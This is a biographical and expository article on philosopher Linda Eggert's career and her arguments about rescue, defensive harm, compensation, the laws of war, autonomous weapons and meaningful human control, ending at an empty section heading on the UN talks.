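# Linda Eggert: career and work on the ethics of harming, AI and war

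## Education, posts and prizes, 2016 to 2026

Linda Eggert is a moral and political philosopher and an Assistant Professor of Philosophy at Stanford University. She also sits on the Faculty Advisory Council of Stanford's ethics centre, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. She works mainly on the ethics of rescuing people and using force on their behalf, and on the moral implications of handing decisions over to artificial intelligence (AI). According to the McCoy Center's profile *Linda Eggert*, the questions she examines in her papers include how a person who was free to give no help can still act wrongly by giving some, and whether the considerations that determine when humans may cause harm extend to AI in self-driving cars and weapons.

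The table lists her posts in order. The dates up to 2022 come from the University of Oxford's faculty profile *Linda Eggert*, and the evidence for the last one is below.

| Years | Post or degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 | DPhil (doctorate) in Political Theory | University of Oxford |
| From 2019 | Technology and Human Rights Fellow | Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, Harvard |
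| 2020–2021 | Fellow-in-Residence | Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard |
| 2021–2022 | Interdisciplinary Ethics Fellow | McCoy Center, Stanford, with Apple University |
| From 2022 | Early Career Fellow in Philosophy | University of Oxford |
| From 2025 | Assistant Professor of Philosophy | Stanford University |

### Doctorate and first fellowships

Eggert moved into philosophy posts after a doctorate in Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. Her thesis, *Justice in armed humanitarian intervention* (2020), is about wars that aim to protect people from atrocities. Neither her Oxford profile nor Stanford University's *Linda Eggert* lists an earlier degree.

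Eggert became interested in AI before she finished her thesis. In 2019 the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School chose her as one of its first fifteen Technology and Human Rights Fellows. Her project was the "Ethics of Autonomised Harming on Roads and Battlefields". "Autonomised harming" is her term for harm where an algorithm, not a person, decides whether and whom to harm. Her first publication on the subject, a discussion paper on autonomous weapons for the Carr Center, came out in September 2022.

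She held the Carr fellowship jointly with another at Harvard's then Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics. Harvard worked remotely throughout 2020–2021, so she did not meet her colleagues there in person. According to the Center's *Annual Report 2020-2021*, Eggert turned doctoral work into articles, finishing six papers on rescue, self-defence and the laws of war, and advanced her second research project, on the ethics of AI. For that project she drafted a paper on delegating moral decisions to AI and worked on another about autonomous weapons.

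"Rights and Rules" appeared in 2022, "Supererogatory Rescues" in 2023 and "Necessity and Other-Defense" in 2024, although Eggert had finished all three by the summer of 2021. Her turn from war to AI was therefore earlier and more gradual than the publication dates make it look, and for some years she wrote on both.

In March 2021 Eggert took part in a workshop on principles for ethical and responsible AI in defence, which Oxford's Centre for Ethics, Law, and Armed Conflict ran for a British government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. She was also co-writing a teaching curriculum for CertNexus, a certification company, for professionals who work with AI and other data-driven technology. The Forethought Foundation awarded her a Global Priorities Fellowship, through which she joined the summer 2021 early-career programme of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

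She was due to start as an Interdisciplinary Ethics Fellow at Stanford's McCoy Center in September 2021. Oxford's profile lists this fellowship together with Apple University, Apple's internal school for staff. Schmidt Sciences confirms in its profile, *Linda Eggert*, that she has taught at Apple University.

### Oxford and the Institute for Ethics in AI

Eggert's biographies differ on her connection with Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which is part of the Faculty of Philosophy. The profile by Principia, an advisory firm that lists her as a Senior Associate, describes her as a Research Associate of the Institute. The LAS Art Foundation's profile places her Early Career Fellowship there.

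Eggert was a Research Associate of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI before she joined its staff. Principia's biography, which gives the earlier role, dates from her 2021–2022 fellowship at Stanford, so she was an associate in Oxford while holding a post in California. The Institute's undated list, *Research Associates*, probably dates from the same period. She joined the staff after the fellowship, according to the Institute's *Do we need new human rights for the digital era?*, the page for a colloquium at which she was a commentator. OxTalks' *Dr Linda Eggert*, from the university's events calendar, dates that colloquium to 2 December 2022. By then she had hosted four lunchtime talks that autumn, on subjects that included artificial agency and the environmental effects of AI.

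The clearest statement of her later position is in a job description for another post, *Early Career Research Fellow in Philosophy/Ethics in AI (AI and Theoretical Philosophy)*, which the University of Oxford advertised on 9 December 2024. Eggert is listed there as one of three Postdoctoral Research Fellows then at the Institute. The Institute is administratively part of the Faculty of Philosophy, so she could be a fellow "in Philosophy" and a member of the Institute through the same job.

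With that job, she also joined Balliol College as an Early Career Fellow, according to OxTalks' *Ethics, AI, and the “right to a human decision”* (2024), the notice for a public lecture she gave online on 10 December 2024. Oxford was advertising a similar post that week, a three-year job that combined research under the Institute's director, John Tasioulas, with a fellowship at Balliol and some undergraduate teaching. Hers may well have had similar terms. Her teaching at Oxford ranged from introductory moral philosophy and the theory of politics to an advanced paper on theories of justice and a course on the ethics of AI and digital technology.

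### The move to Stanford

In 2023 Oxford appointed Eggert to an Associate Professorship of Philosophy, to begin in 2024. Schmidt Sciences (2024) listed her as an incoming Associate Professor at Oxford when it announced its new fellows on 4 March 2024.

She seems never to have taken up the post. In December 2024, when the professorship was due to begin, both the Institute's job description and the notice for the Balliol lecture still used her junior title. Stanford's biographies mention only the Early Career Fellowship from her time at Oxford. Neither university has published an explanation.

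Eggert moved to Stanford in 2025. Stanford University's *H&S welcomes 26 new faculty members* (2025), dated 6 October, lists her among the scholars who had joined the School of Humanities and Sciences that year. The School does not give the month, but that autumn's timetable included her course "Ethics Beyond Consequences". The American Philosophical Association (APA), the professional body for philosophers in the United States, later gave her affiliation as Oxford when it announced its prizes for the second half of 2025. Stanford is the better authority on its own staff, and the APA may have used the affiliation on her prize entry.

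At Stanford she also teaches a graduate seminar, "Adventures in Non-Consequentialist Ethics", and a seminar for final-year students, "When Bad People Create Beautiful Things". None of the courses on her list for 2025–26 or 2026–27 has AI in its title.

### The AI2050 fellowship and the Sharp Prizes

Eggert is a 2023 Early Career Fellow of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and James Manyika co-chair AI2050. The 2023 cohort, announced in March 2024, had nineteen fellows, mostly computer scientists, who could each receive up to $300,000 over two years. The programme asks fellows to imagine that AI has proved hugely beneficial by 2050 and to work on the problems people would have had to solve to get there. Eggert's project, "The Ethics of Delegating to AI", concerns what people might lose morally when they remove human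 decision-makers.

She has also won the Frank Chapman Sharp Memorial Prize of the American Philosophical Association (APA) twice in a row, in 2023 and 2025. The APA awards it every two years for the best unpublished essay or monograph on the philosophy of war and peace. Her winning essay in 2023 was "Duties to Rescue and Permissions to Harm", according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The 2023 Frank Chapman Sharp Memorial Prize awarded to Linda Eggert*. The APA's *APA announces Fall 2025 prize winners* lists the second, which combines her two subjects in a title that begins "The Ethics of Defensive Harming and the Laws of War" and ends "in the Shadow of Autonomous Weapons". Neither title is among the publications on her Stanford profile.

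### Basic concepts

Eggert's papers mostly use vocabulary common among philosophers who write about self-defence and war. The broadest term, non-consequentialist ethics, covers moral theories in which factors such as rights, intentions and fairness matter as well as outcomes. Suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy visitor and transplanting his organs into them. More people would live, but a non-consequentialist can hold that the killing is wrong because it violates the visitor's rights.

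In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Eggert called her approach pluralistic. She prefers to start from a concrete problem and work out what matters morally in it, and objects to applying one theory to every problem. She added that deciding what to do may not settle every moral question, because people can owe something to those whose rights they infringe by acting. Rectificatory justice is the part of ethics that deals with what people owe after a wrong, such as compensation, apology or punishment.

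The right not to be harmed is a claim that each person has against everyone else. A driver may not run over a pedestrian to save time, even if he is late for an important meeting. But people can lose this right, for example by posing an unjust threat, and someone who has lost it is liable to harm. If a man attacks a stranger with a knife and she can stop him only by breaking his arm, she does not wrong him by breaking it. A passer-by who breaks it for her does not wrong him either. Philosophers call the use of force to defend someone else other-defence.

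Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. That person has done nothing to lose her right not to be harmed, so she is not liable to be killed. Many philosophers nevertheless think the bystander may turn the trolley. They appeal to a lesser-evil justification, on which it can be permissible to infringe an innocent person's right in order to prevent a much greater harm. On most accounts, killing one person to save two would not be justified, which is one way the justification differs from simply adding up lives.

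Proportionality is the requirement that harm not be excessive, and it has a legal and a moral version. An air force might want to destroy a bridge on an enemy supply route and expect to kill ten civilians who live beside it. The legal test is whether those deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage of cutting the route. The moral test compares the harm with the good of a just aim, such as protecting a population from massacre. An aggressor has no just aim, so its raid on the bridge could pass the legal test but fail the moral one.

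The legal test comes from international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, which governs how armed conflict is fought, regardless of which side has the just cause. It forbids both sides to target civilians and allows their soldiers to attack each other. This looks odd on the moral account of liability, because a soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, yet the law does not prohibit the invader from shooting him.

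An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a drone that circles over an area until its sensors detect an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify if its pilot picks each target.

Weapons of the first type may create a responsibility gap, where a machine causes wrongful harm and nobody can properly be held responsible. The circling drone might mistake a hospital's equipment for a radar, even though its programmers had tested it carefully and the commander had good reason to trust it. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps occur. A sceptic can reply that the commander should answer for choosing to release a weapon whose targets she could not foresee.

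## Research on rescue and harm in war, 2016 to 2024

In her doctoral thesis, Eggert assumed that lethal force is sometimes permissible to protect people from atrocities, and asked what principles should govern wars with that aim. Daniel Butt, an Oxford political theorist listed in the thesis's library record, was probably her supervisor.

Rescuers in such wars often kill some of the people they came to protect. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces to protect ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Its governments remembered their failure to stop the Rwandan genocide and the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Somalia. As Eggert recounts in *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* (2018), they ruled out ground troops and had their pilots fly above the range of Serbian anti-aircraft weapons. From that height the pilots could not check targets for themselves. NATO lost nobody, but its bombing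 killed an estimated 500 civilians.

### The Beneficiary Principle

Several philosophers have defended shifting risk from soldiers to civilians in this way. Eggert calls their shared idea the Beneficiary Principle. Under this principle, people who stand to gain from an intervention have weaker protection against its side effects than people who do not. If somebody has to bear a given risk, interveners may therefore impose it on the people they are rescuing instead of on bystanders or themselves. The principle covers only harm that interveners foresee but do not intend.

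Eggert lists Jeff McMahan, Gerhard Øverland, Kaila Draper and Helen Frowe among the principle's defenders. McMahan requires that the intervention remove more risk from the civilians than it adds. Øverland appeals to the civilians' interests, since people who live under a murderous government have reason to accept some danger to get rid of it. Draper looks at each civilian's chances when the war begins. Everyone has a small chance of dying in the bombing and a much larger chance of liberation, so even those who later die had better prospects at the start than they would have had without the war. Elsewhere, McMahan says that other factors, such as soldiers' professional duties, may outweigh the principle.

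Eggert accepts that interveners may sometimes endanger the people they rescue, but she denies that the prospect of benefiting those people is what makes this permissible. That prospect cannot make civilians liable to harm, because they have done nothing to lose their right not to be harmed. The victims of a massacre do not threaten anybody, and many philosophers think that even a person who threatens someone else through no fault of his own keeps that right.

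A lesser-evil justification looks more promising, because a harm seems less bad when the act that causes it also benefits the person harmed. Eggert grants this for harms that can be fully compensated. In one of her cases, a man is hanging from a cliff after someone pushed him. A rescuer can save him either by pulling him up in a way that breaks his arm or by knocking over a bystander and breaking her arm. The man should bear the broken arm, since he is still far better off than if he had fallen.

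She then changes the harm to death. The rescuer can pull the man up with a 50% risk of dropping him, or use a method with a 50% risk of dislodging a rock that will kill the bystander below. If the man falls, he gets no benefit that could make up for his death. Eggert thinks the rescuer could toss a coin, and most of the harm that armies do is of this kind.

The civilians have reason to accept bombing that improves their chances, but they have even more reason to prefer a plan under which someone else runs the risk, so saying that they would consent does not help.

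The principle is also harder to apply to groups. McMahan wrote that the Albanian civilians in Kosovo benefited "as a group", but killing some villagers to save their neighbours is not like breaking a man's arm to save his life. Eggert objects using McMahan's own argument that nobody loses protection merely by belonging to a group. A defender could answer that the plan is in everyone's interest when the army adopts it, because nobody knows then who will die. Eggert replies that this shows why it is fair to spread a risk evenly among ten innocent people, but not why those ten should bear it instead of ten others.

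Eggert's main objection is that a rescue benefits people only in comparison with what would have happened without it, and for the victims of an atrocity, that alternative is a wrong they had a right not to suffer. She thinks it makes no sense to count their escape from one wrong as a reason to give them less protection against further harm. This argument depends on there being a wrongdoer. If the man had tripped and fallen over the cliff, she would let the rescuer impose the 50% risk on him.

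An invented example helps to test her reply. Killers will murder all 1,000 villagers in a valley unless an army intervenes. The army can follow Plan A, which will kill 10 of the villagers, or Plan B, which will kill 10 bystanders across a border. Under either plan, 1,000 of the 1,010 villagers and bystanders survive. On the Beneficiary Principle, the army should choose Plan A. On Eggert's view, the villagers' prospect of rescue does not favour either plan, so the army must find another reason to prefer one or choose at random.

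Eggert's reply succeeds against the claim that the villagers have weaker rights than the bystanders, but a defender of Plan A does not need that claim. The ten villagers would have died anyway, so Plan A leaves nobody worse off than if the army had not intervened, while Plan B kills ten people who were never in danger. The villagers have a terrible complaint against the killers, but that does not change what each person would lose through the army's action. It is also hard to see why the army should toss a coin when the danger is a massacre but choose Plan A when it is a flood, as Eggert's treatment of the man who tripped implies. She answers that, other things being equal, the duty to help victims of injustice is stronger than the duty to help victims of bad luck, but the difference seems too small to settle who should die.

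Eggert's position is stronger when the killers would have murdered only some of the villagers. If they would have murdered 300 of the 1,000, then about seven of the ten people who die under Plan A would have lived if the army had not intervened. The defender then has to rely on the reduction in each villager's risk of death, from 30% to 1%. Real interventions are usually closer to this case.

### Compensation

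Eggert's argument about the cliff relies on the philosopher David Rodin's distinction between harms that compensation can make good and harms that it cannot, such as death, torture and rape. She returns to this distinction in "Compensation and the Scope of Proportionality" (2022), where she asks whether the prospect of compensation can make an otherwise excessive harm proportionate.

Eggert argues that a promise of compensation cannot make a disproportionate attack proportionate. Suppose an air force would flatten forty homes to destroy a minor radio mast, which is too much harm for so small an advantage. On her account, the raid would still be disproportionate if the air force promised to rebuild the homes. Proportionality depends on how far compensation could make good a harm of that kind, so deaths carry extra weight whether or not anyone plans to pay. An army that owes compensation and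 refuses to pay commits a separate wrong.

Saba Bazargan-Forward ties permission to harm more closely to compensation. In *Compensation and Proportionality in War* (2017), Bazargan-Forward argued that an army will find it much harder to satisfy proportionality if it expects not to pay the compensation it owes civilian victims. *Compensation and Necessity in War* (2026) went further, arguing that a strike can become impermissible later if the attackers fail to compensate an innocent victim.

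Eggert's view has the advantage that a rich state cannot buy permission to do more damage than a poor one. But a family that gets a new house within a month suffers less than a family that spends ten years in a camp. A commander who knows which will happen seems to have a reason to consider it before ordering the raid.

Her next paper on the subject, *Compensating beneficiaries* (Eggert 2024), is about people whom a justified rescue harms but leaves better off overall. A woman might, for example, lose a leg in the bombing that saves her from a massacre. The usual test compares her situation with what would have happened without the bombing. She would have died, so by that test she has no loss to compensate. Eggert argues that in some cases we should instead compare her situation with what would have happened if people had acted as they ought to. The killers ought to have left the woman alone,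 and she would then still have her leg, so by this test losing it counts as a loss.

Eggert argues that the duty to compensate need not fall on those who caused the harm, so the rescuers, who acted permissibly, do not necessarily have to pay. Bazargan-Forward also separates causing the harm from owing compensation, and assigns the duty primarily to the unjust aggressor.

The 2024 argument extends Eggert's earlier objection to measuring benefits against an unjust alternative. It also complicates her case of the man on the cliff, whose survival was supposed to offset his broken arm. If survival does not cancel a claim to compensation, it can show only that he should bear the injury, and someone may still owe him compensation.

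### The duties of rescuers

Philosophers have found a puzzle about supererogatory rescues, which are good but go beyond what duty requires. Suppose that a fire has trapped two children, and a passer-by would suffer terrible burns if she went in. She is allowed to stay outside. But if she goes in and could carry out both children with no extra sacrifice, it seems wrong to carry out only one, even though saving one is better than saving none.

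In *Supererogatory Rescues*, Eggert (2023) argues that a rescuer who was free not to act has the same duties as one who was required to perform the rescue, and that the rescuer cannot justify harm she causes along the way by pointing out that she could have done nothing.

Many people think that states may intervene against atrocities abroad but do not have to. If Eggert is right, a state that chooses to intervene cannot excuse careless bombing by saying that the victims were lucky to get any help. She seems to have changed her mind about this, since she wrote in 2018 that the right distribution of harm probably depends on whether an intervention is optional or required. One worry about her later view is that strict duties may deter potential rescuers, which would be bad for the victims but would not show that a careless rescue is right.

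Defensive force must also be necessary. Someone who can stop an attacker by knocking him out may not kill him. In *Necessity and Other-Defence* (2024), Eggert asks what this requirement means when more than one person could stop the same attack. On the agent-centred view, each person compares only her own options. Eggert defends a target-centred view, on which people must look for the least harmful way any of them could stop the attack. If Xavier can stop an attacker only by inflicting five units of harm, and Yasmin can and will stop him by inflicting three, Xavier must leave it to Yasmin.

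She adapts one of McMahan's cases to show why. A careful driver loses control of his well-maintained car in a freak accident and is about to kill a pedestrian, who can save himself only by destroying the car with a grenade. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may do so, because the driver chose to drive and the pedestrian did nothing risky. Eggert adds a rescuer who will press a button to raise spikes from the road, stopping the car but only injuring the driver. In this version, the pedestrian may not throw the grenade. Defensive force is meant to prevent harm, not to punish the driver, so it should not matter whether the pedestrian or the rescuer has the less harmful method.

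The same reasoning also limits harm to bystanders. A man may save his own life even if a bystander loses two toes as a result. But if a rescuer could save him with the loss of only one toe, he should let her do it, even if the toe belongs to a different bystander.

In a real emergency the pedestrian may not know about the button. Eggert therefore distinguishes what is permissible given all the facts from what is permissible given a person's evidence, and she concedes that victims are usually permitted to defend themselves when they cannot count on help. But suppose a trolley will break a victim's legs unless he diverts it, which would break a bystander's foot. If someone else can probably stop the trolley in time, he may have to wait and take the risk. She would not require this of him if the trolley were going to kill him.

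People may also have a duty to persuade others to use a gentler method. Eggert connects this to the idea that war should be a last resort. Suppose one country could stop an aggressor through diplomatic pressure, and its neighbour could persuade it to do so. An invasion by the neighbour may then be unnecessary, even if invading is the only way the neighbour could stop the aggressor by itself.

Kieran Oberman would extend the requirement much further. In *Killing and Rescuing*, he argues that killing to save some people can be unnecessary because the killer could instead save other people from a different threat. People could save many lives peacefully by fighting poverty and disease, so his view could rule out much defensive killing.

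Eggert applies the requirement only to choices between different ways of saving the same people. In her example, two villains in different places are each about to drop a victim into a crocodile swamp. A rescuer can save Victim A by killing one villain or Victim B by breaking the other's finger, but not both. Oberman would require her to save B. Eggert would let her toss a coin, because A is a separate person with an equal claim to a chance of survival. This way of being fair to the victims has a serious drawback, since the coin may lead the rescuer to kill someone when she could have saved a life by breaking a finger. Eggert accepts that some moral reason other than necessity might favour saving B.

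### Why the laws of war depart from morality

Eggert also wrote about the gap between law and morality in war, a subject she returned to in her work on autonomous weapons. She starts from revisionism, a school of thought that McMahan did much to shape. Revisionists derive the morality of killing in war from the morality of individual self-defence. On that view, an invader usually does wrong by killing the soldiers who resist him, yet many revisionists think the law should continue to permit it. Critics find this incoherent and say that a moral theory that leaves the law unchanged has no practical relevance.

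In "Rights and Rules" (2022) Eggert answers by borrowing a distinction from debates about justice, between fundamental principles, which state what justice is, and rules of regulation, which people adopt for their effects, given what people know and how they behave. A voting age of 18 is a rule of regulation. Citizens don't all acquire political judgement at 18, but having officials test each person's judgement would probably work worse. The laws of war can likewise be good rules without being an accurate guide to who may kill whom. Soldiers on both sides usually believe that their cause is just, so a law that allowed only the just side to shoot would restrain few of them.

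This defence is harder to accept when an army intervenes to stop a genocide, because the law gives soldiers protecting the killers the same standing as the rescuers. In *Law and Morality in Humanitarian Intervention*, Eggert (2022) considers a rule forbidding attacks on soldiers fighting for a just cause such as this. She uses the rule to find out what prevents the law from following morality even here, and does not propose it as a legal reform. In her view, the rule would be morally attractive whenever it protected innocent people more reliably than treating both sides equally does.

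Eggert argues that the problem stems from uncertainty in international law about when states may use force, and that the familiar objections to bringing law closer to morality do not explain it. The United Nations Charter bans force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and lawyers disagree about whether it allows humanitarian wars without that approval. States that cannot agree whether an intervention is lawful are unlikely to agree on special protection for the soldiers who carry it out.

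The two papers are compatible, but they treat the gap differently. In "Rights and Rules", Eggert defends it as something to expect of sensible rules. For humanitarian wars, she regards it as a drawback that comes with a stable legal order among sovereign states, and she doubts that anyone can close it.

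## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and human control, 2019 to 2025

In 2019, while Eggert was still writing her thesis on humanitarian war, the Carr Center chose her project on autonomised harming. As a fellow there she wrote the discussion paper *Handle With Care* (2022). It applies to machines an idea similar to that of her two papers on the gap between law and morality in war, published the same year. In the acknowledgements she thanks Daniel Butt, probably her thesis supervisor, and two philosophers of war, Seth Lazar and Victor Tadros. Judging by the order of her work, she seems to have carried a question from her writing on war into her writing on machines.

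According to her University of Oxford profile, Eggert works "most recently and inescapably" on the ethics of delegating to AI. In her interview with Schmidt Sciences, she said that all her research on AI is about how far familiar moral principles apply to non-human agents, for example whether a robot may do something that a person may do. She did not say when or why she first asked this about weapons.

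### The argument of "Handle With Care"

A common objection to autonomous weapons is that they might break the laws of war. A robot might mistake a child waving a toy gun for a soldier, and it is hard to see how an algorithm could judge whether harm to civilians is excessive. The roboticist Ron Arkin concluded that autonomous weapons must obey the same laws as human soldiers or not be used in battle.

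Eggert argues that even if engineers could build a weapon that never broke the law, armies could use it to kill wrongly on a massive scale. She therefore thinks legal compliance is the wrong test. Her argument does not depend on the limits of current technology, or on the claim that killing by algorithm always violates human dignity.

Eggert starts from the gap between law and morality, using Ukraine as her example. Russian soldiers may legally kill Ukrainian civilians if they do not intend the deaths and the deaths count as necessary and proportionate to what Russia gains. She calls this morally absurd, because no harm can be proportionate to an unjust goal. The invaders also have the same legal permission to shoot as the Ukrainians who resist them.

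She would let human soldiers keep these permissions. Some fight under duress, and others believe what their government told them, like the Russians who thought they were going to free Ukrainians from "fascist monsters". Even a well-informed soldier can rarely tell during a battle which people have lost their right not to be harmed. Soldiers in these positions are not fully to blame for the wrong they do, and it would be unfair to forbid them to defend their lives.

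Unlike a soldier, a machine feels no fear, has no family to threaten, and can be neither innocent nor guilty. Eggert concludes that the reasons for letting soldiers kill innocent people do not apply to autonomous weapons, so a weapon's compliance with the law does not show that using it is permissible.

The argument works best for duress and self-defence. But Eggert also mentions reasons for the law's permissiveness that don't depend on what soldiers go through. People often cannot be certain which side has a just cause, and treating the two sides differently might destabilise a fragile legal system. A government that invades its neighbour will claim to be in the right whether it sends conscripts or drones. In "Rights and Rules" she had defended the laws of war as rules that people adopt for their effects. On that view, lawmakers should choose the rule for autonomous weapons that would best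 protect innocent people, and it matters less that machines have no excuses.

### Weapons as tools

Eggert considers the objection that autonomous weapons are only weapons, which people decide to use. Those people may sincerely believe that their cause is just, not intend to kill civilians, and judge that any harm to them will be proportionate. If the law is right to excuse a soldier who makes such a mistake with a rifle, it is not obvious why it should treat him differently when he uses a robot.

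She replies that a law can be morally adequate for human conduct but not for autonomised conduct. She says we need to know when, if ever, it is just for a machine to select and harm a person before we ask how people may use these weapons. If it is never just, nobody can use such a weapon justly.

This nearly repeats her conclusion, since the objector denies that the machine's conduct needs its own law. An artillery shell has no fears or excuses either, and nobody thinks gunners need separate laws of war. Eggert can point out that a gunner chooses what to fire at, while a commander who releases an autonomous weapon leaves the choice of victim to the machine. She could add that the commander's own excuses are often weak. An infantryman shoots partly because someone may shoot him, but a commander who sends a drone from a distant base is not defending her own life and may have hours to think.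 However, that point would also count against the pilots of remote-controlled drones and the NATO crews who bombed Kosovo from above the range of Serbian air defences.

### Possible rules for autonomous weapons

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States, Russia and India said that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient. Eggert rejects this view and outlines several alternatives.

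Eggert thinks it would be almost impossible in practice for states to create separate laws for human soldiers and autonomous weapons. Soldiers would keep the present rules, while autonomous weapons could attack people only if those people were overwhelmingly likely to be liable to harm. This would be hard because lawyers would have to define autonomy and somebody would have to determine each target's liability. Her Ukraine example suggests that governments would also have to agree on who was in the wrong before they could apply the rule, and the present law exists partly to avoid the need for such agreement. Ukrainians who resist an unjust invasion are not liable to harm, so Russia could not lawfully use autonomous weapons against them, while Ukraine might be able to use them against the invaders.

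Eggert prefers to give international human rights law a larger role in war generally, while keeping the ban on attacking civilians. Human rights law is closer to her concern with individual rights than the laws of war are, and it also applies outside armed conflict, where police forces might use the same weapons. Sri Lanka made this second point at the UN talks in 2021. Lawyers disagree sharply about how human rights law and the laws of war fit together, and she leaves that problem for later work.

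Until such a framework is feasible, states could let autonomous weapons target property but not people, or allow them only non-lethal force, such as sound waves or lasers that do not blind. These rules are cruder, but nobody would need to decide which side was in the right before applying them. A ban on targeting people would still leave some in danger, such as the crew of a radar station when a drone dives into the radar.

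Eggert says she is not taking a final position on a ban, but she thinks her argument gives opponents of autonomous weapons firmer ground than the worry about legal compliance does. If no such weapon could follow rules based on individual rights, the case against using it would be even more urgent. She answers the possible objection that rules are pointless for weapons nobody should use by arguing that laws of war are sensible even though nobody should fight unjust wars.

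### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch claimed in 2016 that this would protect human dignity, help armies comply with the law and promote accountability. Eggert examines these claims in "Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'", her chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), edited by Jan Maarten Schraagen. Other writers had complained that nobody knew what the phrase meant. Eggert asks what control is supposed to achieve, and takes the phrase to mean direct, real-time control over decisions about life and death.

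Some experts understand control more broadly. Merel Ekelhof points out that people set objectives, specify how to select targets and estimate civilian harm long before anyone activates a weapon, so control need not involve a direct link to the weapon. Eggert replies that control before activation does not remove the need for control afterwards. A programmer may instruct a weapon to attack enemy soldiers, but the weapon later chooses which soldiers to attack, perhaps for reasons that nobody can reconstruct.

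A human supervisor can stop a faulty weapon from firing at civilians, or call off an attack that would kill too many of them. Eggert accepts that this may help enforce the law, but repeats that lawful killings can be wrong. Supervisors would also have to make autonomous weapons follow the moral principles that apply to such weapons, which philosophers have yet to work out. For instance, many moral theories distinguish intended harm from side effects, and it is unclear whether a machine can intend anything.

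Eggert argued in 2022 that a permissive law suits soldiers because they act under duress and with limited knowledge. If a supervisor has to approve each strike, a person with little time and incomplete information is again making the decision, and some of those excuses apply again. Eggert also wrote that the gap between law and morality would persist even with human control. That seems right, but it would then be much the same gap that she was willing to accept for ordinary soldiers.

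Critics often say that letting a machine decide to end a life is an affront to human dignity, because a machine cannot understand the value of a life. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus is sceptical. He says programmers decide that a weapon should attack enemy soldiers, and the machine only makes a "micro-choice" among them. Human soldiers also shoot the enemy because they are the enemy, so he sees no special insult when a machine does it. He thinks autonomous weapons, like other weapons, threaten dignity only if people use them to target civilians or if they cause excessive harm.

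Eggert replies that machines may lack the justifications people have for killing in defence of themselves or others. She adds that humans can grasp the gravity of killing. Leveringhaus doubts that soldiers manage this in battle, but Eggert thinks the capacity may matter even in someone who does not use it.

Eggert is also unsure that human control would protect dignity. Robots lack mercy, but they also lack the anger and panic that have led soldiers to commit atrocities. A sadist may understand what a life is worth and enjoy taking it for that reason. Perhaps people who object to killing by machine want someone to be able to feel guilt or regret for each death, and those feelings are fitting only in a person who had some control over the death. Eggert says we would then have to weigh the importance of such feelings against the lives that faster and more precise weapons might save, and she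 does not say which matters more.

Defenders of human control can accept most of this and still argue that handing the decision to a machine is one way of violating dignity, even if soldiers violate it in other ways. Human control would prevent that one kind of violation. Eggert shows that human control is not sufficient to protect dignity, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

Supporters of human control also hope that it will prevent responsibility gaps, because a person who controls a weapon can answer for what it does. Eggert separates two reasons for wanting someone to answer: punishment and compensation. Only punishment requires a person who is morally responsible and at fault. States can owe reparations for historical injustices even after everyone who committed them has died. If an autonomous drone destroys a family's house by mistake, the state that sent it could owe them a new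 one even though no individual was to blame. Compensation alone would not satisfy Human Rights Watch, which also wants somebody to face punishment for unlawful acts.

Eggert proposes that control matters mainly because it turns a machine's wrongful harms into human failures to prevent them. Suppose an operator sees a drone turn towards a hospital and has ten seconds to call it off. If she does nothing, she is responsible for allowing the attack. If she is watching fifty drones and has half a second, she cannot stop it, and her presence at the screen does not close the responsibility gap. Governments would also need to say when an operator has to intervene, a question Eggert does not try to settle.

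She gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose ability to refuse mattered enormously. In September 1983 he correctly judged that a warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm, and he disobeyed protocol. Leveringhaus argues that autonomous weapons remove this chance to reconsider a decision to kill.

Many non-consequentialists think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so the proposal could let the commander off too lightly by describing the deaths at the hospital as an omission. She sent the drone rather than merely failing to stop it. The proposal fits the operator at the screen better.

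It is also harder to apply when people cannot tell whether they should intervene. In the same collection, Thomas Simpson discusses AI that recommends plans to commanders, who can accept, change or reject them. He argues that much of its military value will come from "unpredictable brilliance", the ability to find good plans that people would not have foreseen. A commander may be able to reject such a plan but not understand it well enough to know whether she should. Simpson thinks responsibility may need to be divided among several people in such cases, as with fully autonomous weapons.

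### Control or autonomy

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Eggert understands meaningful human control as control at the stage of selecting and attacking targets, so she suspects that people who demand such control are really asking for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard disagree because they think a weapon can operate independently while people control the decision to deploy it and the tasks they give it. Eggert objects that this makes autonomy compatible with control by definition. She says that nobody worries about keeping control of a kitchen knife, and that the worry arises with these weapons because they can act without us.

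A similar complaint applies to Eggert's own view, since the conflict follows almost directly from her definition of control as real-time control. Some weapons attack by themselves while an operator stands ready to override them. For these weapons, the practical conflict is between control and speed, because the longer a weapon waits for a possible veto, the more of its advantage it loses. Eggert notes that opposition to autonomy is weaker for missile defence, where speed is essential.

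She concludes that if autonomy is incompatible with the control needed to protect the values at stake, those values prohibit the use of autonomous weapons. This goes further than her 2022 paper, but she still does not call outright for a ban, and she does not want to abandon the idea of meaningful human control.

Eggert also wrote "Autonomous Weapons and Human Rights" for a collection edited by David Edmonds, which Oxford University Press seems to have published in 2024 as *AI Morality*. The University of Oxford lists the collection under an earlier title, *Living With AI*. The chapter presumably discusses the role for human rights law that she had sketched in 2022. Her 2025 prize essay seems to be unpublished, but its title suggests that it returns to the relation between defensive harming and the laws of war.

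### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

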